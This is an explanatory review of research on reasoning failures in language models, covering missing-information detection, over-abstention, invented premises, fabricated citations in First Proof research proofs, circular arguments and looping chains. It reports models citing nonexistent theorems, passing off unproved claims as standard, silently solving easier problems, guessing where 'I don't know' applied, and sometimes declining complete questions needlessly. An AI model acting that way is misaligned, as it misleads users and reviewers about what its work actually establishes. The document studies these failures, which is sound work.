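| Model | Baseline | Warning in the prompt | Supervised | GRIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.6 / 1.8 | 45.7 / 21.0 | 64.6 / 31.6 | 90.8 / 61.6 |
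| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.0 / 20.6 | 81.5 / 54.9 | 90.3 / 62.7 | 88.0 / 73.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 24.2 / 16.0 | 79.2 / 44.6 | 82.4 / 48.4 | 84.6 / 52.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.6 / 41.3 | 88.9 / 66.7 | 92.8 / 63.6 | 96.5 / 72.8 |

The rise from 4.6% to 90.8% isn't typical. For the other three models, a warning that information might be missing achieved most of the gain in detection without any training. In a further test, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model detected 80.4% of the gaps with GRIL and 80.8% with the warning alone. GRIL has a more consistent advantage in solving the problem once the missing sentence is supplied.

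The 4.6% is also uncertain. The paper's appendix says the baseline prompt doesn't mention missing information, but the example it prints from before training includes the instruction to answer "insufficient information". On another test set, the same untrained model detected 41.9% of gaps. The comparison between 45.7% and 90.8% is more reliable, but it may still overstate how well the method works, because the detection rate apparently includes gaps that the model reported only after the program had rejected an answer.

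GRIL also made responses shorter for three of the four models. On Fan and colleagues' mismatched questions, it cut the GapRatio from 0.63 to 0.27 and raised detection from 49% to 88.7%. On their formulas with undefined variables, detection rose from 30% to 99%, but the GapRatio fell only slightly, from 0.43 to 0.40.

The training carried over to commonsense questions and questions that combine several facts, again with information deleted. It also helped when the clarification included irrelevant chatter, raising the 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate from 12.8% to 47.2%.

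All of these models have between 0.6 and 3 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how much a large model would gain. All the gaps are also artificial, because each question is missing exactly one sentence and the training program has a record of which one. In practice, people leave out goals and preferences as well as numbers, and they may not know the answer when asked. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge these limits.

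### Does learning to reason make models less willing to decline?

Shi and colleagues tested this directly by training four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition problems, all answerable. They measured how often each model declined to answer unanswerable questions before and after training. In every prompt, they invited the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know. All four declined less often after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, went from 30% to 8% on UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems. During training, "I don't know" received no reward, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing could only increase a model's reward.

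*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) makes a much broader comparison, using more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some lack necessary context, such as how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the dog's weight is missing. Others rest on a false premise or have no known answer. Two reasoning models declined to answer 24% less often, on average, than the ordinary models they were built from. Letting one of them think for longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but the rate at which it declined unanswerable ones stayed flat or fell. Larger Llama models were no better at declining than smaller ones.

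That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because both reasoning models had learned mainly by imitating other models' chains of thought. The Tülu 3 models are more informative, since their developers released a version from after each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning stage made the models decline to answer less often overall. But for questions with missing context, the rate had already dropped sharply in an earlier stage, when the models learned from example responses. They suggest that those examples included few incomplete questions. Similarly, after Fan and colleagues trained an ordinary model on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to unanswerable formulas, it declined less often and wrote longer responses.

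Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, which compared reasoning and ordinary versions of open models from six families. The researchers told the models that information might be missing and that they should stop and decline if it was. Overall, the ordinary versions were better at declining unanswerable questions than at answering the others. The reasoning versions were worse at declining, even though they needed at most about the first quarter of a chain to identify what was missing. The team also analysed responses from 83 people to a sample of the questions. These people recognised unanswerable questions more reliably than any of the reasoning models, and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones.

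One exception is OpenAI's o1, which declined 55.7% of Fan and colleagues' incomplete GSM8K problems, slightly more than any of the ordinary models they tested. Tong and colleagues' results are mixed. On their benchmark, answer-only reinforcement learning lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 22.8 to 8.7, but they had first trained that model on their own synthetic data, so reinforcement learning may have undone some of that preparation. It raised the score of a Llama model without the preparation from 3.3 to 6.2. When the prompt explicitly allowed "I don't know", the Qwen model declined UMWP questions about as often after reinforcement learning (74%) as before (73%).

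Answer-only reinforcement learning often makes models less likely to decline, but the size of the effect depends on their earlier training and on the prompt. The Qwen result suggests that a model can keep the ability to decline but stop using it unless told that it may.

Most of these scores are for models that have since been replaced. Among larger models, Tong and colleagues tested GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It scored 20.1 out of 100 on their 274 problems, and the other models scored between 4 and 12. Declining earns 50 points, and conditional answers and requests for information earn more, so GPT-5 gave one of those three responses at most 40% of the time. Otherwise, it gave a definite answer, with or without stating an assumption. GPT-5 also graded the responses, including its own, but human experts checked a sample of the grades and agreed with about 98% of them.

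### Questions that were complete

A model that replied "insufficient information" to every question would have a perfect detection rate, so a test also needs complete questions to measure how often the model declines or queries them. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the over-abstention rate.

Without special training, this error is rare. The models in Fan and colleagues' study declined fewer than 2% of the complete GSM8K problems. Training against invented premises can make it more common. Gu and colleagues trained two models to write a verdict on whether the question was answerable before attempting it, and to stop if it wasn't. They compared this with a prompt that told the model to check for missing information first:

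| Model and method | Declined incomplete questions | Declined complete questions | Correct on complete questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, untrained | 18.6% | 0% | 91.8% |
| with the prompt | 52.7% | 0.4% | 89.1% |
| with training | 88.5% | 7.6% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, untrained | 21.1% | 0% | 97.5% |
| with the prompt | 65.8% | 1.2% | 94.0% |
| with training | 72.4% | 5.3% | 93.4% |

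Training was far more effective than the prompt for the DeepSeek model. With training, the Qwen model caught an extra 6.6% of incomplete questions but wrongly declined an extra 4.1% of complete ones, which is a poor tradeoff if most questions are complete. Gu and colleagues argue that in medicine an unsupported answer can do more harm than a needless refusal. That's plausible for medicine, but it doesn't hold for a homework helper.

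The proportion of incomplete problems in training matters too. When Tong and colleagues raised it from 10% to 50%, their Qwen3-8B model's score on incomplete problems rose from 28.3 to 53.2, and its accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems fell from 92.5% to 82.1%. Shi and colleagues used 10%, which raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusals on UMWP from 8% to 85% and lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 90% to 85%. The trained model also declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions, which Shi and colleagues present as evidence that it had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. But they didn't test it on answerable factual questions, so it may have been declining factual questions in general.

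*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that teaching a model to refuse unanswerable questions did not harm its other abilities. Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded models for ending their reasoning once they had worked out whether the question was missing anything. The models got better at declining to answer and kept their ability to answer, and their reasoning was 44% shorter on average.

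Accuracy on complete problems also rose with GRIL, from 52.0% to 69.7% on standard GSM8K for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Qiu and colleagues suggest that learning to check for gaps makes a model more careful. A simpler explanation is that half of the training consisted of solving complete maths problems for a reward. They didn't compare GRIL with training on those problems alone.

They also report that GRIL doesn't make models overly cautious, because precision (the share of "insufficient information" verdicts that are right) rose from 95.1% to 96.1% for that model. But precision depends on how many of the questions are incomplete, and in this test it was half. Combined with the detection rates on the same test, 41.9% before training and 86.1% after, these figures imply that the model wrongly queried about 2.2% of complete problems before training and 3.5% after. (For the 3-billion-parameter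 model, the same calculation gives a fall from 2.5% to 1.7%.)

If only 50 of 1,000 questions were incomplete, the smaller model, at its rates after training, would correctly ask for the missing information in 43 of them. It would also ask for more information in about 33 of the 950 complete questions, so more than four in ten of its requests would be unnecessary.

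## Unsupported claims presented as given or well known

A chain can also rely on an invented premise when the question is complete. Suppose a model gets the full pens problem and writes that the shop adds a free pen to every five, so Maya went home with 6. The question gives everything needed to reach the correct answer, 5, and doesn't mention a free pen. Teaching a model to ask for missing information doesn't address this kind of error, because the question already has all the information the model needs.

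A reader can catch an invented premise in a word problem, such as the free pen, by rereading the question. In research mathematics, the invented premise is more often a claim about something outside the problem, such as a theorem or the content of a published paper, and it may take an expert to see that it's wrong.

### Kinds of asserted premise

The simplest kind of unsupported claim is a detail that the question doesn't contain or states differently. Suppose a question lists which countries on an imaginary map share a border and asks whether three colours are enough to keep neighbours distinct. If the chain of thought adds a border that isn't on the list, it may lead to the conclusion that the map needs a fourth colour, even if every later step is correct.

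A chain of thought can also assume a condition from a familiar version of the problem. In a well-known riddle, a man calls his dog from across a river, and the dog reaches him without using a bridge or getting wet, because the river is frozen. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) moved the scene to a hot, rainy day and asked whether the river was more likely to be frozen or the dog to be bald. The river is frozen in the original riddle, but the hot day makes that less likely here.

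Models made a similar substitution in research mathematics. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) tried GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think on ten questions that they had solved but not yet published. A common response to one question replaced its special family of polynomials with a better-known family, for which a published paper already gave the answer.

Another of the ten questions shows how a false claim can pass as a standard result. Martin Hairer asked about the Φ⁴₃ measure, a probability distribution over random fields in three dimensions. He wanted to know whether it still assigns probability zero to the same events after every field is shifted by a fixed smooth function. It does not. In some attempts, the model started from the premise that the Φ⁴₃ measure assigns probability zero to the same events as a simpler distribution, the free field. It reasoned correctly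 from that premise and so reached the wrong answer. The premise is true in two dimensions but false in three, so it closely resembles something an expert would know.

A real theorem becomes an unsupported premise when a chain of thought applies it where its conditions fail, or leaves out one of the conditions. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a further set of ten problems. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had to show that a certain random process has at most one stable long-run distribution. Its proof needed a property to hold at every starting point, but the real result it cited guarantees the property only at almost every point. Closing that gap was the main difficulty of the problem.

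Then there are fabricated citations. For a problem in geometry, the same model stated a "Quoted Theorem" and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The paper contains no such statement. (The theorem was also equivalent to what the model had to prove, which makes the argument circular.)

These kinds overlap. Momus, a Princeton system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, invented a wrong definition of the property it had to establish and credited that definition to a paper written before anyone had defined the property in that setting.

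An unsupported claim can still be true. ProofCouncil, an academic system that runs several models on each problem, presented a crucial claim as a fact from the literature and cited two papers, but one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true, but they rejected the solution because they thought proving the claim would take substantial work.

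### Familiar puzzles with changed details

The dog riddle is one of 149 variants that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues wrote by hand from 25 well-known puzzles. Each variant changes a constraint, a number or another detail so that the old answer no longer fits. (The variants are therefore not paraphrases.) The models were nearly perfect on the original puzzles, but even the best of them, all released by May 2025, missed about 40% of the variants:

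| Model | Correct out of 149 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69 |
| GPT-4o | 44 |

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues use the term "phantom recall" for a confident answer that fits the puzzle a model remembers instead of the variant it was given. Writing a long chain of thought before answering seems to help. The reasoning model o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o got wrong, while GPT-4o solved only three that o3 got wrong. But the two models differ in other ways, so the chain of thought may not explain the whole difference.

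Because a wrong answer alone doesn't reveal an invented premise, the team split 50 chains from five small open models into sentences and classified each sentence by whether its premise and its conclusion were correct. GPT-4o then did the same classification automatically. Among the faulty premises, it labelled 21 to 23% as unsupported assumptions, depending on the model, and 18 to 22% as distortions or fabrications of the puzzle's clues, which together make up roughly four in ten. The most common label, at 24 to 27%, was for premises that were true but insufficient for the conclusion. Most of the rest were errors carried over from earlier steps or assumptions wrongly derived from earlier information.

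The order of these categories isn't reliable. The five shares range from 13% to 27%, while an even split would give each category 20%. GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators only 71% of the time, and that much disagreement could easily change the ranking. The finding that invented and distorted premises are common is more secure than any claim about which error is most common.

The team also tried prompts that told the models not to use outside knowledge or make assumptions about missing information. Accuracy rose by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points across all five small models. The best of them, a Qwen model, went from 49.7% to 56.4%. Some of the new instructions concerned only the format of the answer, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from fewer invented premises. A model also can't follow the ban on outside knowledge literally, because rejecting the old answer to the dog riddle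 requires knowing that rivers freeze only in cold weather.

### Hidden assumptions in proofs

A model can guess the short answer to a puzzle, but a proof has to justify every step. For *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) built RFMDataset, a set of 200 school and undergraduate proof problems, and gave it to ten reasoning models. One of them, an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, also judged every proof, including its own, and sorted the errors into ten types.

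Invalid deductions, hidden assumptions, vague arguments and incomplete proofs were the most common types of error for all ten models. A hidden assumption here means using a theorem or operation without establishing the conditions it requires. One example is differentiating a function that the problem only describes as continuous. The function |x| is continuous but has no derivative at 0, so a proof that differentiates it there rests on a false assumption. Circular reasoning was a separate and less common type.

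The best model, a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, proved 59.5% of the problems. The original DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 each proved 14%. The model that judged the proofs was one of the two top scorers, and the other came from the same family, which may have helped them both. People who checked a sample of the verdicts mostly agreed with them. When they disagreed, they found that the judge was usually too strict. For example, it could mark a proof as incomplete for correctly using an unfamiliar theorem without proving it. The scores therefore depended on what the judge accepted as background knowledge, as well as on the models' mistakes.

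Guo and colleagues then added prompts that asked three of the models to reflect on likely errors. One told the model to check its answer step by step. Another told it to reason rigorously and prove every non-trivial theorem that it used. The figures are the percentages of problems proved:

| Model | Original prompt | Check each step | Prove theorems used | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro | 24.5 | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.0 |
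| o4-mini | 21.0 | 24.5 | 20.5 | 23.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 37.0 | 36.0 | 32.5 | 37.5 |

The largest gain and the largest loss were each nine problems out of 200, or 4.5 points. Each model attempted each problem once, so ordinary variation between runs could account for many of these differences. The experiment is also only an indirect test of remedies for hidden assumptions, because the prompts were meant to reduce invalid deductions, vague arguments and incomplete proofs. No prompt specifically told the model to check a theorem's conditions before applying it.

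These scores are now out of date. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) discusses ten research results, in fields from group theory to quantum information, that an internal OpenAI model proved and then translated into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in October 2026 and reported full solutions to 63% of them, and 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet confirmed that the statements proved in Lean matched the original problems. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level.

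### What referees found in research proofs

A system that can prove hard theorems still sometimes invents a step it needs. The First Proof project documents this in the most detail because specialists read the solutions line by line.

In the first batch, the mathematician who set each question commented on the best answers from the project's own tests in February 2026. Two of the ten questions got a correct answer, and one of those answers improved on the human solution. After the project published the questions, AI systems run by companies and the public together solved at least six, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. It was sometimes unclear how much people had helped those systems.

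The failures often involved a claim falsely presented as established. On a question in representation theory, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro made the same choice as the human solution and reduced the problem to showing that one integral isn't zero. For that last step, it cited a "standard" existence result with a condition that can never hold. On a question in topology, several runs cited lemmas that weren't in the papers they named, and one run made up an entire paper. On Hairer's question, GPT 5.2 Pro sometimes found the right answer in a note on his homepage and said the note contained a detailed proof, when it contains only a brief sketch.

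The second batch, in June 2026, had formal refereeing. Thirty experts assessed 39 solutions from four systems without knowing which system had written which. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which OpenAI entered without any surrounding software, passed on five problems. Its five failures have a good deal in common:

| Field | What the solution relied on | What the referees found |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Two lemmas credited to published work | The cited works contain neither, and a weaker version of one would settle a form of an open conjecture |
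| Metric geometry | A theorem credited to Guth | The paper contains no such theorem |
| Random processes | A property said to hold at every point | The cited result gives it at almost every point |
| Tropical geometry | "Standard arguments" and several citations | The arguments are insufficient and the citations irrelevant |
| Operator algebras | A paper cited for the main technical result | Applying the paper would take a significant amount of further argument |

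In all five cases, the citation or stock phrase given for the decisive step didn't support it. None failed mainly because of a calculation error. Abouzaid and colleagues noticed that solutions from all four systems tended to work through the routine parts in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones.

Part of the explanation may be that mathematicians write "by standard arguments" when they leave out a derivation, which makes the phrase a natural continuation for a model that has none. The prompt probably contributed too. It required a complete proof or a careful citation for every intermediate statement, instructed the model not to return until it had a complete proof, and didn't include the option of admitting a gap.

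Other systems did report gaps in their proofs. On the geometry problem for which ChatGPT invented a theorem, ProofCouncil made some progress and stated clearly that it hadn't proved the result. ProofCouncil mainly used the same GPT-5.5 Pro model as ChatGPT, but also tried to check its citations and cost about 27 times as much to run. The referees found wrong, irrelevant or invented citations in two of its nine solutions, compared with seven of ChatGPT's ten.

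The success rate was higher by the third batch, in October 2026. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten new problems and ProofCouncil solved nine. The referees judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. An inadequate citation often means that a solution failed to credit earlier work, so these figures don't show how many claims lacked support. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among ProofCouncil's components, so it is hard to tell how much of its advantage came from checking and how much from using several models.

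This batch also introduced negative scores for wrong solutions. If a correct proof earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and a blank earns 0, submitting a proof raises the expected score only when it's more likely than not to be right. Siege, Anthropic's entry based on Claude Opus 5.5, submitted nothing for five of the problems and solved three of the other five, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). The open-weight system Humanize answered every problem incorrectly, so a penalty doesn't guarantee that a system will recognise its own bad proofs.

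### Auditing a proof for unsupported premises

In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) tried to detect these claims automatically. They use the term "premise smuggling" for asserting a non-trivial claim without proof or citation, usually in words that make it sound like background knowledge. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than those in First Proof's own tests, write eight proofs for three of the first-batch questions. All eight were wrong or had substantial gaps.

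One of the two researchers read the proofs and found that each relied on at least one unsupported claim. In one, Flash presented the same false equivalence that Hairer had seen, between the Φ⁴₃ measure and the free field, as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". In another, it treated a result as following directly from a definition when it didn't.

Their automatic audit has two stages:

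1. A program searches the proof for phrases such as "fundamental result", "well-known", "standard argument" and "clearly", and collects the sentences that contain them.
2. A language model reads each sentence with about 300 characters of surrounding text. It flags the sentence only if the claim is non-trivial, the argument depends on it, and no proof or citation is visible.

The first stage selected six sentences. The second flagged five of them and crashed on the sixth because of a formatting error. All five flags were correct according to the human reading, and the flagged sentences came from four of the eight proofs.

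The audit missed the other four because the assumptions in those proofs were unstated. One proof applied a formula for a certain kind of integral as if an extra factor in the question made no difference, although that factor was the point of the question. Two used results from a better-understood setting without showing that they still held. The fourth expanded an expression by the rules of ordinary algebra, which need a correction in three dimensions. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee suggest a further pass that compares the conditions of every named theorem with the situation in the proof. They estimate that this would have caught three of the four, but not the algebraic expansion, which had no name to search for.

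The sample is tiny, and its proofs weren't independent, because they answered only three questions. Even if they had been, a 95% confidence interval for the share that the audit catches would run from about 16% to 84%, and five correct flags out of five would be compatible with a true rate as low as 48%. The same person defined the error, built the audit and decided which flags were right. Good proofs also contain phrases like "it is well known that", often for things that really are well known, but no proof in the sample was correct, so the experiment can't show how often the audit would flag a good one.

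The researchers separately checked the citations in the eight proofs, using a program that extracted 22 and searched for each in an online archive of research papers. It matched 16 and left six unresolved, and the researchers didn't confirm that any of those six were fabricated. This doesn't show that all 22 were real, and even the matches could be wrong. The matching rule accepted any paper that shared an author's surname, and it once matched a citation about representation theory to a paper about gravitational waves.

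In these proofs, the main problem was unsupported claims without a false citation, whereas ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's failures in the second batch usually came with a citation. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee suggest two explanations for the difference. Stronger models may know more specific results and cite one when they need support, or the three questions may have been more likely to produce the other kind of error. Eight proofs aren't enough to decide between these explanations.

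### What looking up sources can fix

Retrieval-augmented generation is a common remedy for invented facts. A program searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt for the model to use as it writes. A program can also check a finished chain by looking up every work it cites. It must then confirm that each work exists and contains the claim attributed to it, and that the claim applies to the case at hand.

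An invented paper fails at the first step, and the theorem credited to Guth fails at the second. The result that ChatGPT misquoted takes more care to check, because the source is real, the topic is right and the error is between "every" and "almost every". The third step can be as hard as checking the proof. For the operator algebra problem, the referees agreed that the cited paper could lead to a proof, but the answer left out the work of applying it.

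This procedure doesn't cover claims that have no citation. Flash called the equivalence of the two distributions a fundamental result but gave no title to look up. Its proofs for Hairer's question did cite some real theorems, but confirming those wouldn't have exposed the false premise. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee conclude that retrieval wouldn't have fixed any of the eight proofs. They doubt that supplying the literature on the Φ⁴₃ measure would help either, if the model could still make claims without a source.

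That last point is probably too strong. Physicists and mathematicians have long known that the equivalence fails in three dimensions, and a passage in the prompt saying so would make the model less likely to write the false premise. But to retrieve that passage, the system first has to flag the claim for checking, and a model is unlikely to search for something it treats as common knowledge.

Searching for every claim, with or without a citation, would catch more, but in new research a true claim may not appear in any paper. ProofCouncil's unsupported "fact" was missing from the literature, and the referees still thought it was probably true, so a failed search doesn't show whether a claim is false or only unproved. For the altered dog riddle, the only source worth checking is the question itself. A search might do harm, because it would mostly return the familiar version with the frozen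 river.

There is some evidence that web access isn't enough to prevent unsupported claims. In First Proof's first batch, the answers to a question about symmetry groups relied on the same false theorem whether or not the prompt discouraged web search. In the third batch, GPT-6 Astra had web search, but fewer than half of its solutions had adequate citations.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee propose requiring a system to derive every claim its argument depends on, support it with a source it has retrieved and verified, or label it as unverified. The label would turn a hidden premise into a stated assumption, even when nobody can determine whether the claim is true.

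## Arguments that assume their conclusion, and chains that loop

Papers on language models use "circular reasoning" for two different failures. *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) uses it for begging the question, which means assuming the claim that needs proof. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for chains that repeat the same digits or sentences until they reach the length limit. An argument that begs the question reaches a conclusion, but a looping chain may never reach one, even if all its statements are true.

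A question can also be circular but logically consistent. In a puzzle equivalent to one in Bae (2026), *Phantom Paradoxes*, Ann says that Ben is telling the truth, Ben says that Cal is lying, and Cal says that Ann is lying but Ben isn't. It sounds like a paradox but has exactly one solution, in which only Cal is lying. On average, four open models called solvable circular puzzles like this one inconsistent 31 percentage points more often than versions without the circular references.

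### How a restatement hides the circle

Mahdavi and colleagues illustrate begging the question with a bad proof that √2 is irrational, meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it. The proof starts from the assumption that √2 is irrational. The next step is that irrational numbers aren't fractions, so √2 isn't a fraction and is therefore irrational. This circle is easy to spot because the first and last lines are the same. Replacing √2 with √4 in the proof would "prove" that √4 is irrational, although √4 is 2.

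A circle is harder to see when the premise and the conclusion use different words. Here is a made-up example:

> 1. Suppose √2 = a/b, where a and b are positive whole numbers with no common factor.
> 2. Squaring both sides gives a² = 2b².
> 3. It is well known that twice a positive square number is never a square number.
> 4. So a² can't equal 2b², which contradicts line 2.
> 5. Therefore √2 is irrational.

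Line 1 is the usual start of a proof by contradiction. It assumes the opposite of the conclusion, so it isn't circular. Line 2 is correct algebra.

Line 3 makes the argument circular. The equation a² = 2b² is equivalent to √2 = a/b, so line 3 is true exactly when √2 is irrational. But because it contains no roots or fractions, it looks like an independent fact about whole numbers. Lines 4 and 5 follow correctly, and every statement offered as fact is true, but anyone who doubts line 5 has just as much reason to doubt line 3.

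The condition in line 1, that a and b have no common factor, is a clue because no later line uses it, although the standard proof needs it. If a² = 2b², then a² is even, so a is even and equals 2c for some whole number c. That gives 4c² = 2b², or b² = 2c², so b is even too. Then a and b share the factor 2, which contradicts line 1. A proof that never uses one of its conditions may be missing the hard part.

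Line 3 could also have a justification of its own. The prime factorisation of a square contains an even number of 2s, while that of twice a square contains an odd number, so the two can't be equal. With that explanation added, the same five lines make a good proof. A premise equivalent to the conclusion is therefore circular only if it also lacks independent support.

In the pens problem, the reader could find the circle by merging statements that mean the same thing. Here, the reader has to work out that lines 3 and 5 are equivalent, and in research mathematics an equivalence like that may itself be a theorem. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro made a circular argument of this kind when it falsely credited a result to Larry Guth, with a citation in place of "it is well known".

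Mahdavi and colleagues also print a real proof by a model. The problem concerns a polynomial P(x, y, z) whose value stays the same if z becomes xy − z, if y becomes zx − y, or if x becomes yz − x. The task is to prove that P is a polynomial in the single quantity t = x² + y² + z² − xyz. The model first checks that t has the same three symmetries. For the first of them, it calculates

> x² + y² + (xy − z)² − xy(xy − z) = x² + y² + z² − xyz

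This is correct, and so are the other two calculations. After this page of correct work, the model writes in one sentence that P depends only on t, because P and t both stay the same under all three changes. But that inference is what it had to prove. The calculations prove only the easier converse, that every polynomial in t has the three symmetries. A simpler case shows why the inference fails. Both x² and x⁴ stay the same if x becomes −x, but x² isn't a polynomial in x⁴.

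### Two circular answers in First Proof

In First Proof's first batch, Lauren Williams set a question asking for a Markov chain, a process that moves at random between states with fixed probabilities. In the long run, a typical Markov chain spends a fixed share of its time in each state, and Williams specified these shares using a family of polynomials. She ruled out using those polynomials to describe the transition probabilities, because that would make the problem trivial.

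The best answers in the project's own tests used a standard method called the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs the target shares as an input. In its simplest form, the process proposes a move from state a to state b and accepts it with probability

> min(1, π(b)/π(a))

where π is the target share of each state. Take two states with target shares of 25% and 75%. The process always accepts a move from the first to the second, and accepts a move back one time in three. The traffic in the two directions balances, since 0.25 × 1 = 0.75 × ⅓, so the shares come out as intended. But they would for any other target too, so the construction reveals nothing about Williams's polynomials.

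Abouzaid and colleagues report that some answers replaced the forbidden polynomials with an equivalent formula. The transition probabilities still came from the distribution that the Markov chain was supposed to produce. Williams regarded this as a slight variant of the same trivial solution.

These answers are circular in their construction, which uses the intended result as an input. Strictly speaking, they don't beg the question, because the algorithm is valid and the resulting chain has the right long-run shares. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee therefore classify the case as "silent problem reformulation", in which a model solves an easier problem than the one it was given.

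Their own experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a clearer case of begging the question. The problem, from representation theory, was whether there must be a single function W such that, for every object in a certain class, some second function V makes a particular integral finite and nonzero everywhere. The correct answer is yes, but in one run Flash answered no. It described where a related function becomes infinite, called this a "fundamental result", and concluded that the integral couldn't always be finite.

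That conclusion follows only if no choice of W and V cancels the infinities. The question is whether a suitable choice exists, so Flash's proof assumes the negative answer it then derives. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's automatic audit flagged the proof for the phrase "fundamental result", but the circular assumption was in the next inference, which the proof leaves unstated.

### How often graders found it

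For *Brains vs. Bytes*, seven evaluators with backgrounds in olympiads or doctoral study graded solutions by five models. The 455 problems came from the shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2009 to 2023. DeepSeek-R1 did best, with 3.8% of its solutions correct, while Gemini 2.0 and o1-mini had none. The evaluators labelled each flawed solution with one or more of six fallacies:

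- generalising from a few examples
- proposing a method without showing that it works
- inventing facts
- begging the question
- finding an answer by trial and error without ruling out others
- making a serious calculation mistake

Inventing facts was the most common fallacy for four of the models and the second most common for the fifth. Proposing a method without verifying it came second overall, and begging the question was less common than either. Guo and colleagues, who graded school and undergraduate proofs, likewise found circular reasoning less common than hidden assumptions and invalid deductions.

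Begging the question was more common in geometry than in other subjects. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest this is because more geometry problems require a sequence of logical statements and can't be solved by algebraic manipulation.

The counts may be too low, because well-hidden circular reasoning resembles other errors. An evaluator could reasonably label the polynomial proof as an unverified proposal, or label an invented theorem that is equivalent to the conclusion as an invented fact. The evaluators could choose several labels, and their team lead reviewed the results for consistency, but the evaluators still had to notice that the theorem was equivalent to the conclusion.

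The five models were poor at finding fallacies of any kind. When shown a correct solution and one with an obvious fallacy, and told that exactly one was correct, they chose the right one 46% to 57% of the time. Much stronger models have since replaced all five, so the older models' success rates and mix of errors are not a good guide to current systems.

### Chains that never conclude

Duan and colleagues built LoopBench to study reasoning chains that loop. GPT-5 wrote its 700 problems, 100 for each of seven tasks. Three tasks involve long calculations: square roots, long division and Newton's method for finding roots. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, route planning, and logic problems about who knows what. The instructions require the model to write out every step.

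A number loop is a block of digits that repeats for more than 500 tokens in total. A statement loop is a sentence or group of sentences that keeps recurring. These are the percentages of LoopBench problems on which some of the models looped, with the open models at a moderate level of randomness and the commercial ones at their default settings:

| Model | Number loops | Statement loops | Total |
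|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1 | 44.9 | 62.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0 | 36.0 | 50.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 29.9 | 12.0 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4 | 4.3 | 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 24.8 | 0.6 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 4.4 | 0.3 | 4.7 |

Number loops occurred in all kinds of models, while statement loops occurred mainly in reasoning models. Statement loops were most common in models that had learned to reason by distillation, that is, by imitating the chains of a stronger model.

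Loops were rare on ordinary benchmarks. No model looped on more than three of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME, an American school maths competition, or on more than 7.5% of a sample of 200 graduate-level questions. The Claude and Gemini models didn't loop on either set.

How often models loop depends on the settings, though. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open models on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, with no randomness in how the models chose tokens. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models looped in 76% of responses at 1.5 billion parameters and in 37% at 32 billion. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from Duan and colleagues, who defined a loop differently and applied a mild penalty for repeated tokens.

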